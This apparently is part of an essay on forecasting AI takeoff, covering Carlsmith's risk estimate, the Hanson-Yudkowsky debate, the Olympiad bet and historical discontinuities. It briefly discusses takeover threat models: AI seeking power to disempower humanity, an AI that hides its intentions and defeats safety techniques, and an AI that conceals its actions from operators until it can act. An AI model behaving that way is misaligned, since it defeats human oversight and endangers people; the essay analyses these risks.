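Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, used a chain of premises to estimate the risk that AI systems would permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gave each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. He did not assume foom or a single dominant AI.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% |
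| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| That is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

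The product is about 5%. Carlsmith warned against taking the number too seriously, since his low and high estimates for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by ten percentage points would bring the product to 12%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low.

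### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks this method tends to produce low probabilities whatever the truth. He calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential nominee. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 75%.

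People who estimate the chances of later stages often fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier ones had happened. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong and is otherwise weak. Strong candidates pass each stage 90% of the time and weak ones 40% of the time, so the candidate has a 45% chance of passing the first. Using 45% for every stage gives a 0.8% chance of passing all six. But a candidate who has passed four stages is probably strong and has a 64% chance of passing the last two. The correct chance of passing all six is 5.7%, about seven times as high. Ignoring a shared cause, which makes a collection of evidence seem too strong, therefore makes a chain of stages seem too unlikely.

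Yudkowsky also thought that people overlook other ways to reach the outcome and that they avoid assigning probabilities near 0 or 100%. Multiplying ten probabilities of 80% gives only 11%, so a skeptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. He concluded that nobody should use this method.

Yudkowsky had called the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman (2016) replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had made each step conditional on the earlier ones and had looked for other routes but found none that mattered. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided beforehand how high the chance would have to be for him to sign up. He admitted that it is hard to take imaginary evidence fully into account. But he pointed out that businesses routinely predict sales by multiplying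 the share of customers who complete each step, and do much better this way than by guessing the total.

Kaufman is right that multiplying probabilities is not itself the mistake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities does not require independent steps. The total risk is the chance of disaster through the chain plus the chance of disaster outside it. Carlsmith knew his premises did not cover every route to disaster, so he suggested adding one or two percentage points for other power-seeking scenarios.

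Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got about 5% again. This is only weak evidence that the number of steps did not distort his answer, because he had deliberately kept his estimates consistent. He noted that a short argument can also have hidden steps. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* reviews the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares predict human extinction. It identifies three explicit premises in the book and two equally important ones that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for.

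Another reviewer of the book, a blogger called Bentham's Bulldog, put the risk at 2.6%. He listed five things that could prevent disaster and multiplied the chances that each would fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, accused the blogger of the multiple-stage fallacy even though he had used conditional probabilities. Harms thought the blogger had left out routes such as people using an obedient AI to commit mass murder, or humans gradually losing influence, although the blogger had given misuse a separate 8% chance. Harms also showed that careless steps can produce an alarming number. If someone guesses a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI in each of the next hundred years, the chance of surviving all of them is only 37%. A long chain of steps makes its final outcome look unlikely, so people can use one to argue against either survival or extinction.

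### Many routes with one root

Adding up routes can exaggerate a risk, just as multiplying stages can understate it. *Disjunctive Arguments Can Be a Reverse Multiple-Stage Fallacy* considers routes that cannot happen together, so their probabilities add. If there are ten routes and a forecaster guesses 5% for each when the right figure is 2%, the total comes to 50% instead of 20%. People seldom do this sum and instead just say that their case is disjunctive, which leaves no figures to check.

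MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses that word for the claim that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. It lists speed and mathematical ability among many advantages that could each be enough for this. The argument is close to Yudkowsky's from 2008 and needs the same test for shared assumptions.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for fearing power-seeking AI depends on one such assumption, a strong version of instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence is roughly the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad thinks the leading defenses of this idea do not establish a version strong enough for the argument. If he is right, Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth premises all become less likely, and so do many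 other stories about AIs taking control. But if the strong version is true, those premises support one another, and a forecaster who treats them as independent will underestimate the risk.

People who expect safety measures to work have the same problem. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. But if a single cause, such as an AI that hides its intentions, had a 1% chance of defeating all ten, the risk would be at least a hundred million times higher.

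### Foxes and hedgehogs

Karnofsky thought that cluster thinking resembled the most successful methods of prediction. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who divided experts into foxes, who draw on many ideas, and hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades and found that the foxes were more accurate. In a passage that GiveWell quotes from Silver, Tetlock said that foxes often do in their heads what a group of hedgehogs could do together.

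Tetlock's result has several limits. Simple statistical rules did better than even the foxes. He also compared people who already thought differently, so he did not show that a hedgehog would improve by imitating a fox. Silver considered himself a fox, but he made the six-stage forecast about Trump a year after Karnofsky quoted him.

It is also hard to say which kind of thinker Hanson and Yudkowsky each were. Yudkowsky explained life, human intelligence and AI with one idea, optimization, which makes him look like a hedgehog. But Hanson could look like one too, because he applied economics to almost everything, including minds that did not exist yet.

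Tetlock's experts mostly answered questions about events like those they had seen before, such as elections and changes in economic growth. Karnofsky thought sequence thinking could lead to a deeper understanding that would help people predict what happens in radically unfamiliar situations. That is the strongest reason to take a causal argument like Yudkowsky's seriously even when most other perspectives point the other way. But Karnofsky added that people gain this understanding only if they keep testing and challenging their ideas, and in 2008 nobody could test Yudkowsky's ideas on a self-improving AI.

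## Predictions and bets that tested the rival models

Nobody has yet seen one AI outgrow the rest of the world, but by late 2026 people can check much of what Hanson and Yudkowsky said in 2008 about the developments that would lead to it. Forecasters seldom face such a check. During the debate, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Disappointment in the Future*, reprinted a list of Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for the following decade. Kurzweil had expected people to dictate most of their text and to let special highways guide their cars on long trips. Yudkowsky thought Kurzweil had included too many details that nobody could have known, and he did not conclude that technology moves slowly. Hanson commented that scoring such a list properly requires a probability for each item and a rival forecast of the same items.

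The 2008 debate contains rival forecasts but hardly any probabilities. A reader can therefore say who turned out right on each point, but not how surprised either man should be by the results. The overall tally also depends on which remarks the reader chooses to count.

### The claims from 2008

Most of Yudkowsky's checkable claims come from *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, which lists the paths to powerful AI that his analysis allowed and those it ruled out. Hanson's appear in several posts from the same week.

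| Claim | Who made it | Situation in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI with humanlike skill at one job will be able to learn many | Yudkowsky | The leading systems are general models | Mostly right |
| Different AIs will trade little of what they have learned | Yudkowsky | Developers routinely copy, adapt and imitate trained models | Mostly wrong |
| People should not expect intelligence from big neural networks they don't understand | Yudkowsky | The leading systems are such networks | Wrong |
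| Programmers are unlikely to push an AI smoothly up to average human ability | Yudkowsky | Progress has looked much like this | Mostly wrong |
| An AI that programmers push well past human ability will not just keep improving smoothly | Yudkowsky | AI does a growing share of AI research, but there has been no foom | Undecided |
| Brain emulation will probably come before hand-built AI | Hanson | Nobody has emulated a human brain | Wrong |
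| Serious AI projects will import the knowledge in Cyc, if knowledge matters as much as Lenat thought | Hanson | Developers train their models on ordinary text instead | Wrong |
| AI needs a vast amount of content inherited from humans | Hanson | Models learn from an enormous body of human writing | Right |
| Feeding raw data into the right architecture will not produce human-level intelligence | Hanson | This is close to how developers build the leading models | Mostly wrong |
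| Groups that share standards will beat loners who start from scratch | Hanson | Most developers use similar designs and build on one another's work | Mostly right |
| No single AI project will get far ahead of the others | Hanson | Several companies have models of similar strength | Right so far |

Yudkowsky's best prediction was about generality. A chess program can beat people in its own narrow way, but he did not think anyone could build an AI that was a good biology researcher without it also being able to learn other jobs. He compared an AI with humanlike skill in only one profession to a global economy that could make toasters but not dishwashers. He took Hanson to believe that many specialized AIs together could do everything humans do but no single one could, though he warned that he might be attacking a straw man. Today a single model can write software, translate a contract and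 prove a theorem.

Yudkowsky's claim about trade fared much worse, and his case for a local takeoff relied on it. In his example, two AIs that see an apple for the first time each form their own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. He expected this barrier to prevent each AI's improvements from spreading to others. He pointed out that programmers in 2008 almost never bought learned content for a new AI, and said that anyone who expected this to change would have to argue for it.

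In *Shared AI Wins*, Hanson predicted that AI would follow the pattern of nearly every new technology, which starts out in a wide variety of styles and then settles on a few standards. Steam-powered cars and pneumatic mail, for example, were once serious contenders. He argued that academics and visionaries had little reason to make their AI systems compatible, but that companies with customers would have reason to.

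Developers have since found ways around the barrier. Many adapt a model that somebody else has already trained. They can also train one model on another's answers, which works even if the two have different designs, because the models share a human language. Yudkowsky was right that nobody can easily move a concept from one network to a different one, but his argument for locality required all these kinds of sharing to be hard. He had also expected cheap computing power to make it easier for each project to redo the learning itself. Instead, training a leading model has become so expensive that most people would much rather reuse one.

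Hanson has been right about locality so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have models of similar strength, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind. However, the leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so outsiders may underestimate their lead. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull away only after its AI could do most of the work of improving itself, so close competition before that point is weak evidence about what would happen after it.

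### Content, architecture and understanding

Hanson wrote in his December 7 post, *Wrapping Up*, that the dispute might come down to how powerful architecture is in AI. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small modular ones. He thought AI researchers were spending too much effort on new architectures for systems that were "starved for content".

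Hanson thought Cyc, Lenat's store of everyday knowledge, had the right priorities and a spectacular size and scope. Yudkowsky called it hopeless. He suggested replacing all the English names in an AI's memory with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with little beyond counting and some simple logic. Hanson replied that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, and that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to develop first.

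Yudkowsky judged Cyc correctly, but progress toward general AI did come from written language. By learning to predict text, language models pick up facts, habits of reasoning and much else that nobody entered by hand. Hanson had said that an AI would need "to inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage", and that he meant anything that helps a mind direct its attention well, not just facts such as the capital of France. He was right, and Yudkowsky's low opinion of stored English sentences would not have led anyone to expect this.

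Yet Hanson also wrote that it was "pure fantasy" to think someone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right "math-inspired architecture". His defenders could fairly reply that human writing is not raw data, since people have already put thought into it, and that developers refine their models with feedback and carefully chosen tasks. These points support his reasoning more than his prediction. Yudkowsky came closer to the truth in the same exchange, when he said he expected an AI to start with much less built-in information than a human baby and to learn the rest as it ran.

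Hanson returned to the subject in 2010 by comparing minds to cities. New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organized it, but nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities and build one vastly better than all the rest. Cities work because people get lots of details right, and he thought minds were the same. Trained networks do contain a huge number of details. But a large company can find them in months by running an automatic training process with a fairly simple recipe, whereas Hanson had expected many firms to accumulate them slowly.

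Yudkowsky's worst miss came in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*. He listed five popular plans for building AI, all of which he thought let people avoid having to understand intelligence:

1. Buy a computer that performs as many operations per second as the brain, and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
3. Type in an enormous number of common-sense facts.
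4. Scan a human brain and copy its parts.
5. Evolve an AI by simulating natural selection.

Yudkowsky granted that the fourth and fifth plans would work eventually, given enough resources, but he did not say this of the first, which most resembles what succeeded. He mocked such plans for imagining that one could hit the problem with "a really big rock", but computing power turned out to be very effective. He also warned that people who do not understand how their AI works cannot count on it to behave well. That is a separate claim, which success at building such systems does not refute.

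His most demanding prediction concerned AI that programmers improve from outside. He allowed that they might bring such an AI smoothly up to average human ability, but said this was unlikely and would count somewhat against him. He ruled out the next stage, in which the AI passes a very smart human and becomes mildly superhuman without gaining insight into its own workings, and keeps improving at a steady pace.

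AI may now be at that stage. Models have solved famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the leading companies' code, but no model has pulled far ahead of the rest. Their abilities are still uneven, and their growing role in AI research could be the start of the feedback Yudkowsky expected. Because he set no deadline, one can always say that the threshold has not been reached yet. Even so, each year in which AIs do AI research and progress stays fast but not explosive should make a steep threshold less believable.

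### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that played the board game Go. Its predecessor had learned partly from expert human games. The new program started with only the rules, played against itself for three days and became superhuman, and it went on to become the strongest version so far. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side, for three reasons:

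- **Architecture.** DeepMind had simplified the design, thrown out centuries of accumulated human knowledge about Go, and ended up with a better player. By his recollection, Hanson had expected that kind of knowledge to prevent rapid gains.
- **Locality.** One laboratory had pulled ahead without buying parts from a whole economy of other AI firms.
- **Speed.** Within about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, with no self-improvement at all.

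Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small system could beat the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Computer scientists had already found many simple, general tools with superhuman performance at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition to these tools. But programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of such tools, and he did not see how finding one more could be much evidence either way.

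Several readers thought he gave the result too little weight. They argued that if earlier Go programs needed a complicated mix of tools and AlphaGo Zero did not, then one tool had replaced many. Others noted that a trained copy of AlphaGo Zero could play only Go, a game with fixed rules in which both players can see everything.

Hanson said the best way to judge how complex a strong, broad system must be is to look at how complex actual ones are, and that artificial ones would provide more evidence once they existed. Language models are the closest to such systems so far, and the evidence from them favors Yudkowsky's view on architecture. Their basic design is short and repetitive, and developers have made them far more capable mainly by adding data and computing power.

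But language models also contradict the lesson he drew from Go. They get most of their breadth from human knowledge, whereas AlphaGo Zero got better when its designers discarded it. An AI can learn Go on its own because the rules determine who has won. Few tasks in the economy have such a clear test of success, although mathematics and programming come close. The laboratory's lead did not last either. In 2018, researchers at Facebook released their own open version of the method.

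The point about speed is stronger. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had "lost money betting against the speed of its capability gains". He argued that, on the spectrum from Hanson's view to his own, the outcome fell beyond his own end. This argument can be valid, because an outcome favors whichever theory gave it the higher probability, even if that probability was low. If, to use invented numbers, Yudkowsky's view gave such rapid progress a 5% chance and Hanson's gave it 1%, the outcome would favor Yudkowsky's view by five to one. But neither man had written down a probability beforehand, and Hanson had never denied that AI could improve quickly at a single task.

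The size of the surprise is also in doubt. In September 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano told Yudkowsky he was still overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo was. Yudkowsky had remembered skilled forecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. A reader found that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open had given AlphaGo a 65% chance the day before the match.

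### Why the 2021 talks produced so few bets

Christiano had helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback. He expected AI to transform the world gradually, because many people would already be investing heavily in whatever was about to become valuable. He and Yudkowsky discussed this in writing in autumn 2021 and kept looking for something to bet on.

Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample in EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. One estimate suggested that a version of DeepMind's earlier program MuZero would have needed four times as much data. Christiano did not find a fourfold improvement extraordinary, because by his rough guess methods for this task had already improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next. He also said that his confident predictions were about crowded fields, while this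 one was small and had little money at stake. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he pointed to an event, he heard that the present was too unlike the future Christiano had in mind.

Christiano also objected to picking out surprises after the fact. An event with a 10% chance happens fairly often, and someone who claims credit for expecting it must also count as misses all the times he expected a surprise and did not get one. In an example with invented numbers, Christiano gives a 10% chance of a big jump this year in each of ten independent research fields, and Yudkowsky gives 20%.

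| Fields that jump | Evidence favors |
|---|---|
| None | Christiano, by 3.2 to 1 |
| One | Christiano, by 1.4 to 1 |
| Two | Yudkowsky, by 1.6 to 1 |
| Three | Yudkowsky, by 3.5 to 1 |

A single jump therefore counts slightly against the forecaster who expected more jumps. The two would have needed to list the fields in advance to learn anything from EfficientZero.

Christiano offered to bet on almost any event Yudkowsky named, preferably in AI, and expected to win more often than he lost. But when they tried particular questions, they tended to agree. Yudkowsky asked what machine translation would be like in 2024. Christiano's middle guess was that it would work in real time, about as well as a better-than-average bilingual person typing at full speed, and that nobody would make much money from it. Yudkowsky expected much the same.

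Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, suggested taking a basket of performance measures and betting on how many would rise faster than the existing trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky was nervous about how Christiano would define a break in a trend. He also expected most measured trends to continue in the short run, partly because researchers work hard to improve whatever people are measuring. He imagined proposing a trend of his own, such as the shrinking time AI takes to go from human to superhuman level at a game, and Christiano saying he would also bet on it continuing, which would again leave them with nothing to bet on.

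Yudkowsky explained the difficulty by saying that he and Christiano each believed their own model followed from observing the present world, and neither thought of it as a strange theory that ought to make strange predictions. An argument about the Wright brothers shows how their models differed. Yudkowsky thought general AI would be like the first airplane, which flew one day when nothing earlier had and which nobody could have foreseen by studying the travel industry. Cotra replied that, on Christiano's view, AI had already had its first flight, perhaps with AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the years since were like the decades of investment that turned a flimsy prototype into commercial aviation. People who hold these two views can expect nearly the same news every year until general AI either arrives suddenly or turns out to have developed gradually from systems that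 already existed.

Bets on the end of the process are hard to settle for another reason. Yudkowsky thought that, on Christiano's view, the world economy was more likely to double within some four-year period before AI ended the world. Christiano was happy to bet on this. But Yudkowsky could win only once the world seemed to have less than four years left, when he would have little time to spend the money.

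### The Olympiad bet

They did find one disagreement, over whether AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for high-school students. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance, under rules that also required the AI's makers to publish the system beforehand. Yudkowsky thought this was low and said his own probability, without the publication rule, was at least 16%.

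Christiano, who had been to the Olympiad in 2008, first thought that gold was well over five years away and put it at 4%. He then went through ten past contests and found that in some years a contestant could win gold with only four problems solved. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published the final terms in February 2022:

| Event, in any contest from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
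|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest wins gold within the normal time limits | 8% | 16% |
| Such an AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | No number |

He specified in advance that the sixth problem would count as the hardest, with two exceptions. The third would count instead if the sixth was about geometry, or if the third was about combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things) and the sixth was about algebra.

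Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* records more detailed rules that Christiano wrote later. The AI had to submit a single proof for each problem and would get no partial credit. Its makers had to choose the software and settings beforehand, so a company could not run a hundred systems and report the one that won. At one point before the result was known, traders put the chance of gold at 45%.

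DeepMind had come close in 2024, when its systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They also exceeded the time limit, taking up to three days on some problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and DeepMind each announced that its language model had solved five problems within the limit and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that the gold question had resolved yes.

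However, neither company's model solved the hardest problem in 2025, which was the sixth, a puzzle about covering a grid with tiles. The definition of "hardest" mattered in 2024. DeepMind's system solved the sixth problem that year, which very few of the students managed. But that problem was about algebra and the third was about combinatorics, so by Christiano's rule the third was the hardest, and the system failed on it. Christiano was right to think an AI was unlikely to solve the hardest problem, but Yudkowsky had given no probability, so nobody can say which of them did better.

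### How far one result should move anyone

The strength of a result as evidence is the probability that one forecaster gave it, divided by the probability that the other gave it. Yudkowsky gave the gold medal 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the ratio is 2. Christiano called this one bit of credit for Yudkowsky, since a bit is one doubling. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84%, or about 1.1, which would have given Christiano only an eighth of a bit. He would have gained less because both men expected no gold.

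Someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor Yudkowsky as the better forecaster by two to one, or 67%, and someone who had given him only a 10% chance should move to 18%. In the original debate, the estimates of the chance of foom were 1% and 70%, which differ by a factor of 231 in odds. Closing that gap would take about eight independent results this strong, all favoring the same side.

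Even a factor of two is too large an update on who is right about takeoff. One reader of Christiano's post suggested a factor of 1.05, because neither man had studied the subject for long, and Christiano agreed that people could reasonably update very little. A forecast about a mathematics contest depends on many things besides a theory of takeoff. If a believer in foom should have given gold a 12% chance and a believer in gradual takeoff 10% (again, invented figures), the result favors foom by only 1.2 to 1. Another reader had guessed 30%, and so did nearly twice as well as Yudkowsky, without offering a theory.

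Christiano had also written that he expected to raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% if an AI won gold, because he would take the win as a sign that engineering effort could produce results faster than the slow, smooth growth of machine learning systems suggested. He said he would raise it somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some years and failed on the hardest problems, which is what happened. For his numbers to be consistent, he should also have planned to lower the probability to about 28% if no AI won gold.

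Christiano's explanation of his mistake, written before the 2025 contest, is more informative than the score. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks in a field he knew well, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the forecast he disagreed with most. Christiano also said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He had imagined that a fairly traditional theorem-proving program might win gold in a lucky year, when 28 points or fewer would be enough. Instead, language models won gold in a year when it took 35 points. He was right that the hardest combinatorics problems would remain unsolved longest, but AI reached gold by a route he had thought much less likely.

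### Hanson's and Yudkowsky's later assessments

In his 2017 reply, Hanson still saw no reason to expect foom. He granted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong, and repeated his estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress averaged over all fields. That estimate now looks far less plausible than his doubts about one project taking over the world.

Yudkowsky conceded more, though he did not always count it against his own view. In a discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds AI safety work, he wrote that deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had presented to Hanson. Bensinger, Tallinn and Yudkowsky published the exchange in 2021. Yudkowsky used the admission to warn that reality could again be more extreme than the part of his view he felt sure of. That is a reasonable warning about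 speed, but the surprise came from systems that did not redesign themselves and whose makers did not understand them, so the surprise hardly supports the rest of his 2008 model.

Yudkowsky also conceded in late 2021 that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein was a little larger than he used to think. One of his favorite claims was that this distance is tiny on the full scale of intelligence and that an AI should cross it very quickly. But Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone, even after DeepMind had a method that improved with more computing power. When he and Ngo discussed what this meant for science, he still thought it would be odd for AIs to spend a long time able to converse like humans and run their own companies without being much good at science.

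With Tallinn, Yudkowsky described takeoff in three parts. An AI may first go down a "slide", getting more capable as its makers add computing power and training. If it slides far enough, it goes over an "edge" and into a "fall", where it improves itself to superintelligence. Yudkowsky was confident about the fall but said his model did not strongly constrain how fast the slide would be. This account fits the history of deep learning better than his 2008 posts do. It also makes his view harder to test, because almost any rate of progress before the edge is compatible with it, and he did not say how anyone could tell that the edge was near.

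## Past technologies as a guide to an unprecedented one

Hanson forecast the next jump in growth from only three or four earlier ones. Later writers used larger collections of cases, such as records for ships and bridges, the time scientific fields have taken to reach their goals, and the slow spread of electricity. With more cases, they could calculate base rates, but each writer still had to argue that AI would share the features that mattered in those cases.

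### Counting sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, set out to learn how often technologies improve abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the previous trend the progress came. Suppose a machine's best performance was 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new version now reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

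AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs. They kept those for which they could find data and ended up with 38 trends, which are not a random sample. For each new record, they extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve, and noted any jump more than ten years ahead of it. They called a jump "large" if it exceeded a hundred years and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend, since a new point can easily miss a line drawn through sparse or erratic data.

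| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Over 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| Robust | 20 | 16 |
| Over 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 |

The 14 jumps in the last row came from ten events, because one event can affect several trends. About a third of the trends had such a jump at some point, but many of the histories are long, and the average chance of a large, robust jump in any one year was only about 0.1%. These jumps accounted for about 14% of all the progress in an average trend. The 0.1% is the better starting point for estimating whether AI will jump next year. The 14% is closer to the question Hanson and Yudkowsky were debating, which was how AI would cover one particular stretch of progress.

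All these figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate count in *A prior for technological discontinuities* found a "big" jump in 12 of 50 technologies. For comparison, the author supposes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would make the share 8% rather than 32%.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve a researcher extends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship from 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and on a curve that rises toward infinity the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Hanson and Roodman differed in much the same way over the world economy, so a takeoff that looked like a sharp break to one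 of them might be on trend for the other. Ship sizes did not keep accelerating, however, and by many measures nobody built a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern* for forty years.

### What the largest jumps had in common

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the ten events behind the large, robust jumps.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
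| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
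| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature for superconducting | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' first airplane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the fastest ocean liners. Airplanes then got steadily faster, but none could break the Atlantic speed record until 1919, when one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. That airplane was about four times as fast as the best liner. The missile is an even clearer case, because a missile that coasts most of the way must travel at several thousand knots to cross the ocean at all.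 The first one to cross was therefore bound to break the record by a huge margin. Grace thinks someone watching the progress of rockets could have predicted this.

Two of the others came from new physics. Chemical explosives took about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The early nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Physicists had understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, until they found a family of materials that included one that superconducts above 90 kelvin.

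Jumps were most common in features that were not the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. Sixteen trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each. Six trends that measured how well a product did its job had only two jumps between them, neither large. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. Even nuclear weapons did not clearly make explosives more cost-effective, although the evidence is weak.

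The two AI trends in the study were both smooth. Chess programs had no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, and AlexNet, the image-recognition network from 2012, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Overall, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing argument for expecting a large jump in AI above the very low base rate, though it treats the question as open. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can.)

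Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in fourteen of those a change coincided with a jump. This pattern fits Hanson's history of growth modes, but Grace calls it a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump in AI would probably start a faster trend instead of being a single leap. Even then, one project would not necessarily end up in control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after the largest recent jump in the table, and it did not take over the world.

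### Does a slightly worse AI come first?

Christiano also expected fairly continuous progress, but he argued for it from how people develop technology. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the growth the world is used to. His basic argument has three steps:

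1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would speed up growth and increase military power almost as much.
3. The world will therefore already be changing very fast when the incredibly intelligent AI arrives.

Christiano thought this pattern had held very well in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He expected it to hold for AI too, because developers would be trying to make useful systems all along, and a cruder system would already be worth using. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, since a cruder AI could also improve itself, but more slowly.

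Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees seems to be a counterexample, since chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not for the ability to develop technology, and that a trait can change abruptly when nothing is steadily improving it. AI companies, by contrast, will select for usefulness. AI Impacts' figures support this distinction, since jumps were common in incidental features and rare in measures of how well a product worked. However, six trends is a small sample, and Grace still listed as an open question whether jumps are less likely when people put more effort into improving a measure.

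In September 2021 Yudkowsky responded to the essay almost line by line. He accepted the first step in some sense but thought the second was invalid. He asked where one could find the company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but produced little power. Similarly, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would wait, while one that could hide everything might act. He also thought Christiano had dismissed the comparison with chimpanzees too easily. Evolution had found a fairly small change that produced many new abilities at once, so AI researchers could find one too.

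The Atlantic records support Yudkowsky's argument, because an airplane with 95% of the necessary range cannot cross the ocean. But the economy consists of many tasks, and an AI that became good enough at them one at a time would change it gradually. His argument holds only if one threshold matters far more than the others, such as the AI's ability to improve itself or to deceive its makers completely.

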